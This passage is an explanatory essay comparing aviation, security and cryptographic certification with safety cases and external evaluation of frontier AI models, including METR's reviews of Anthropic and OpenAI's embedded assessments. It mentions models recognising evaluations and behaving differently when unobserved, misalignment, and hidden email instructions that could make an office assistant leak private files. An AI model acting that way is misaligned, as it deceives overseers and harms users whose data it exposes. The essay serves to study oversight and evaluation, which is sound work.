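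The developer writes high-level requirements for what the software must do, breaks them down into low-level requirements for each piece of code, and tests the program against both. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program opens the spoilers only if both landing gear legs are compressed. A faulty version that checks only the left leg would still pass tests with both legs compressed and with neither compressed, so the developer also has to test with only the left leg compressed and with only the right.

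DO-333, a 2011 supplement on formal methods, lets proofs replace many of these tests. If a developer proves that a function meets its low-level requirements for every input, the function doesn't need unit tests. The method has to be sound, and the developer has to justify its assumptions. A proof about source code counts for the compiled program only if the developer also shows that the compiler preserved the proven property.

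When no test reaches a piece of code, developers learn that the code has no purpose or that a requirement is missing. Dropping tests loses this information, so DO-333 requires other evidence that the requirements are complete, that there are no unintended data flows, and that no code is left over. A sorting function proved only to return numbers in order should fail the completeness check.

Certifiers still require tests on the computer that will fly, because only a run on that hardware can reveal that the program writes to the wrong address or mishandles a sensor signal.

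Airbus was using formal verification before DO-333 existed. For the A380, it used a proof tool called Caveat on part of its most critical software and dropped the unit tests for the functions it had proved, but kept the integration tests. It also used a tool called aiT to calculate an upper limit on how long flight control programs could take to run. Analysis does this better than testing because the slowest run may depend on a rare state of the processor's cache that testers never produce, but the limit's reliability depends on how accurately aiT models the processor.

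### Security products and cryptographic modules

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its highest level, EAL7, is called "formally verified design and tested". The developer writes formal versions of the security policy, the product's outward behaviour and its high-level design, and proves that they agree. The step from design to code needs only an informal argument, so EAL7 requires less proof about code than seL4 has.

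Evaluators from a licensed laboratory then repeat all the developer's tests, add their own, and try to break in with the skill, time and equipment of a serious attacker. They also inspect how the developer builds and delivers the product. Products that reach EAL7 tend to be simple, such as data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. The evaluation covers the threats that the developer lists, so a buyer who hasn't read the list knows little about what the certificate means.

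FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the chips, devices and software libraries that encrypt data. Its approved algorithms, such as AES, have withstood years of public attempts to break them, and a laboratory tests each vendor's implementation. It checks whether the module gives the right answers to inputs from NIST, whether its source of random numbers is unpredictable enough, and whether it stops working when one of its self-tests fails. At the higher security levels, the laboratory also attacks the casing to see whether opening it makes the module erase its keys.

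Each certificate lists the processors and operating systems on which the tests ran. A vendor may claim that the module also works in other environments, but NIST doesn't vouch for that. Testing only the listed environments can miss errors like the SHA-3 fault in libcrux, which appeared only on processors without a particular instruction.

| Scheme | Design evidence accepted | Evidence still demanded | Who checks |
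|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Proofs in place of many reviews and tests of code against its requirements | Tests on the target computer; evidence that the requirements are complete and the proof tool is sound | Independent staff at the developer; the aviation regulator or its delegates |
| Common Criteria, EAL7 | Formal policy, specification and high-level design, with proofs that they agree | A complete repeat of the developer's tests; attempts to break in; inspection of development and delivery | A licensed laboratory, supervised by a national certification body |
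| FIPS 140-3 | Algorithms that NIST has already approved | Tests of the implementation, random numbers, self-tests, key handling and, for hardware, the casing | An accredited laboratory, then NIST and its Canadian partner |

Of the three, only DO-333 lets proofs replace a large amount of testing, and it does so one objective at a time. US nuclear rules similarly let analysis replace some tests of passive reactor features. To skip a test under any of these rules, a developer has to identify the test and explain which evidence makes it unnecessary.

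### Safety cases for AI

No comparable standard for AI models lists the tests that a proof may replace. AI developers have instead borrowed the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three main parts. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "this model cannot help someone make a virus". Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A good safety case also states the conditions under which its argument is valid, so that people know when to redo it.

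Lee and colleagues treat formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, alongside others such as experiments, expert judgement and operational data. A design guarantee therefore supports one step of the argument, and each of its assumptions is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

Suppose a company uses an office assistant with a CaMeL-style policy check and claims that no hidden instruction in an email can make the assistant send a private file outside the company. The developer has proved that this holds if every private file has the right label and every action passes through the policy check.

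| Assumption | Evidence it needs | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The property covers the leaks that matter | A review by people who handle the files; attempts to leak a file's contents in a summary or a web link | The assistant gets a new tool |
| Private files have the right labels | A hand check of a random sample | Files arrive from a new source |
| Every action passes through the check | A code review; attempts to reach a tool by another route | Any software update |
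| The proof is valid | A second proof checker; false theorems that the checker ought to reject | The proof tools change |
| The running program is the proved one | A comparison of the installed program with the proved version | Every release |

If the company checks 3,000 randomly chosen private files and finds every label correct, it can claim that at most 0.1% are wrong. With a million private files, up to 1,000 might have the wrong label, and the theorem doesn't cover those files. The company could accept that for meeting notes but not for medical records.

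Lee and colleagues explain why older safety cases transfer poorly to AI. Engineers write an aircraft's specification before they build it, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Developers often have no agreed right answer to test against, so they argue that a model is no worse than what it replaces. A supplier may also update the model without telling the company that uses it.

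The design guarantee for the assistant is a theorem that doesn't depend on which language model writes the plans, so it still holds when that model is updated. But if a language model also assigns the labels, the evidence about the labels is no longer valid after each update to that model.

### The EU's rule on similar models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models for each serious risk. A signatory can skip this for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The only other exemption is for signatories that look for qualified evaluators early and fail to find any.

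The reference model generally has to have gone through the full risk assessment itself, and the developer must know it well. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- There is no known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk.

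This exemption makes sense for a smaller or slightly revised version of a model that outsiders have already examined. Ariane 5 would have failed the third condition, since its engineers knew that it flew a different path from Ariane 4. The second condition is weaker, because benchmarks of ability reveal little about how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. The code has no similar exemption for a new kind of model whose developer argues that its design is safe. Such a model would have to undergo external evaluation at least once before a successor could skip it.

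### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the complexity of new abilities makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

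That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases into the company's process, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

An outsider could test the 35-second figure with a stopwatch, but it would be much harder to test whether anyone would notice a problem soon enough to give the order. OpenAI is therefore right to be cautious about the term "safety case", because its best evidence covers the containment around a model and leaves open questions about the model itself.

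### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) into eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive, and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The evidence comes from earlier models, adversarially designed training, the training of the current models, and an alignment assessment. Each line of evidence supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

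Together they could justify "very unlikely" only if they don't share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they weren't confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring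 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding as models improve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are gaining ability on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. If the estimate is right, such an argument holds for about half as long as it used to.

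METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's February report did not establish this. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Because METR also checked the report's evidence, Anthropic learned that its survey was nearly useless for supporting the conclusion.

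In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) found several subclaims weak, but weeks of deployment without a major incident raised its confidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who sees only the developer's argument can find weak reasoning more easily than missing facts.

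Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees get company equipment, workspace and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

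OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which has METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangement also includes a dispute procedure, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Anthropic's team has broader access on paper, but OpenAI's use of several organisations makes it more likely that one evaluator will catch what another misses.

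Deeper access has already produced more specific findings. METR used extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It concluded that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The second finding matters even if nothing went wrong, because a threshold is useful only if someone notices when a model crosses it.

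METR also wants to change when evaluations happen. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For misalignment, METR considers such periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising than the usual check of one model at release. That seems right for this risk, because a model can do harm inside a company before any customer sees it.

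### The case against more testing

More external testing costs money and time, and it can make people too confident.

METR's latest work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. That is a tiny expense compared with training a frontier model, although it excludes the time of Anthropic's staff. Broader testing costs more. A complete agent remains expensive to assess, according to Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at the AI company Hugging Face, whose view EconoTimes reports. Testing the model alone isn't enough, because a weaker model with better software around it can outperform a stronger one.

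Certifiers can reduce this cost by not testing what a proof has already established. Airbus did this with its unit tests. Evaluators of the office assistant could skip testing it on thousands of emails with hidden instructions and spend the time checking file labels and looking for ways around the policy check.

Delaying approval does the most harm when the new product is safer than the old one. A vendor that fixes a fault in a certified cryptographic module may have to wait for approval of the new version, and customers who must use certified modules have to keep using the faulty one until then. This is a strong objection to making every change wait for a full review, but a weaker one to testing itself, because a regulator can let urgent fixes through and test them afterwards. DO-178C also lets developers analyse what a change affects and retest only that. For an AI model, though, a small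 change in training may affect behaviour anywhere, so developers find it harder to show that a partial retest is enough.

The most serious of the three objections is that certification can give false reassurance. In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University showed that a library from the chipmaker Infineon generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern that made the private keys far too easy to calculate. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. It had been in the library since at least 2012, yet chips using the library had passed evaluations under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2.

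Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a similar complaint about AI, arguing that METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

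METR has publicly criticized Anthropic, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly to it, and Anthropic has since given up its veto over the embedded team's findings. But Gyges is right that a company can end a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic's comparison of METR's team to resident bank examiners is too generous, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

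How much a clean evaluation should reassure anyone depends on how often the evaluators would catch a real problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious flaw. If the evaluators would catch it half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to

0.10 × 0.5 / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%

If evaluators would catch a flaw only one time in ten, the chance stays at about 9.1%. Neither result proves safety, but the first evaluation was still worth having. Evaluators can estimate their own catch rate by having someone else plant flaws, much as the Signal team put old bugs back into its code.

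Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that anyone can yet verify AI companies' safety claims. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that outsiders should focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evidence for themselves and tell which evaluators do good work.

This is the best reply to the fear of false reassurance, but it conflicts with the companies' right to redact. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how fast the company was progressing. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know where they have to take its word.
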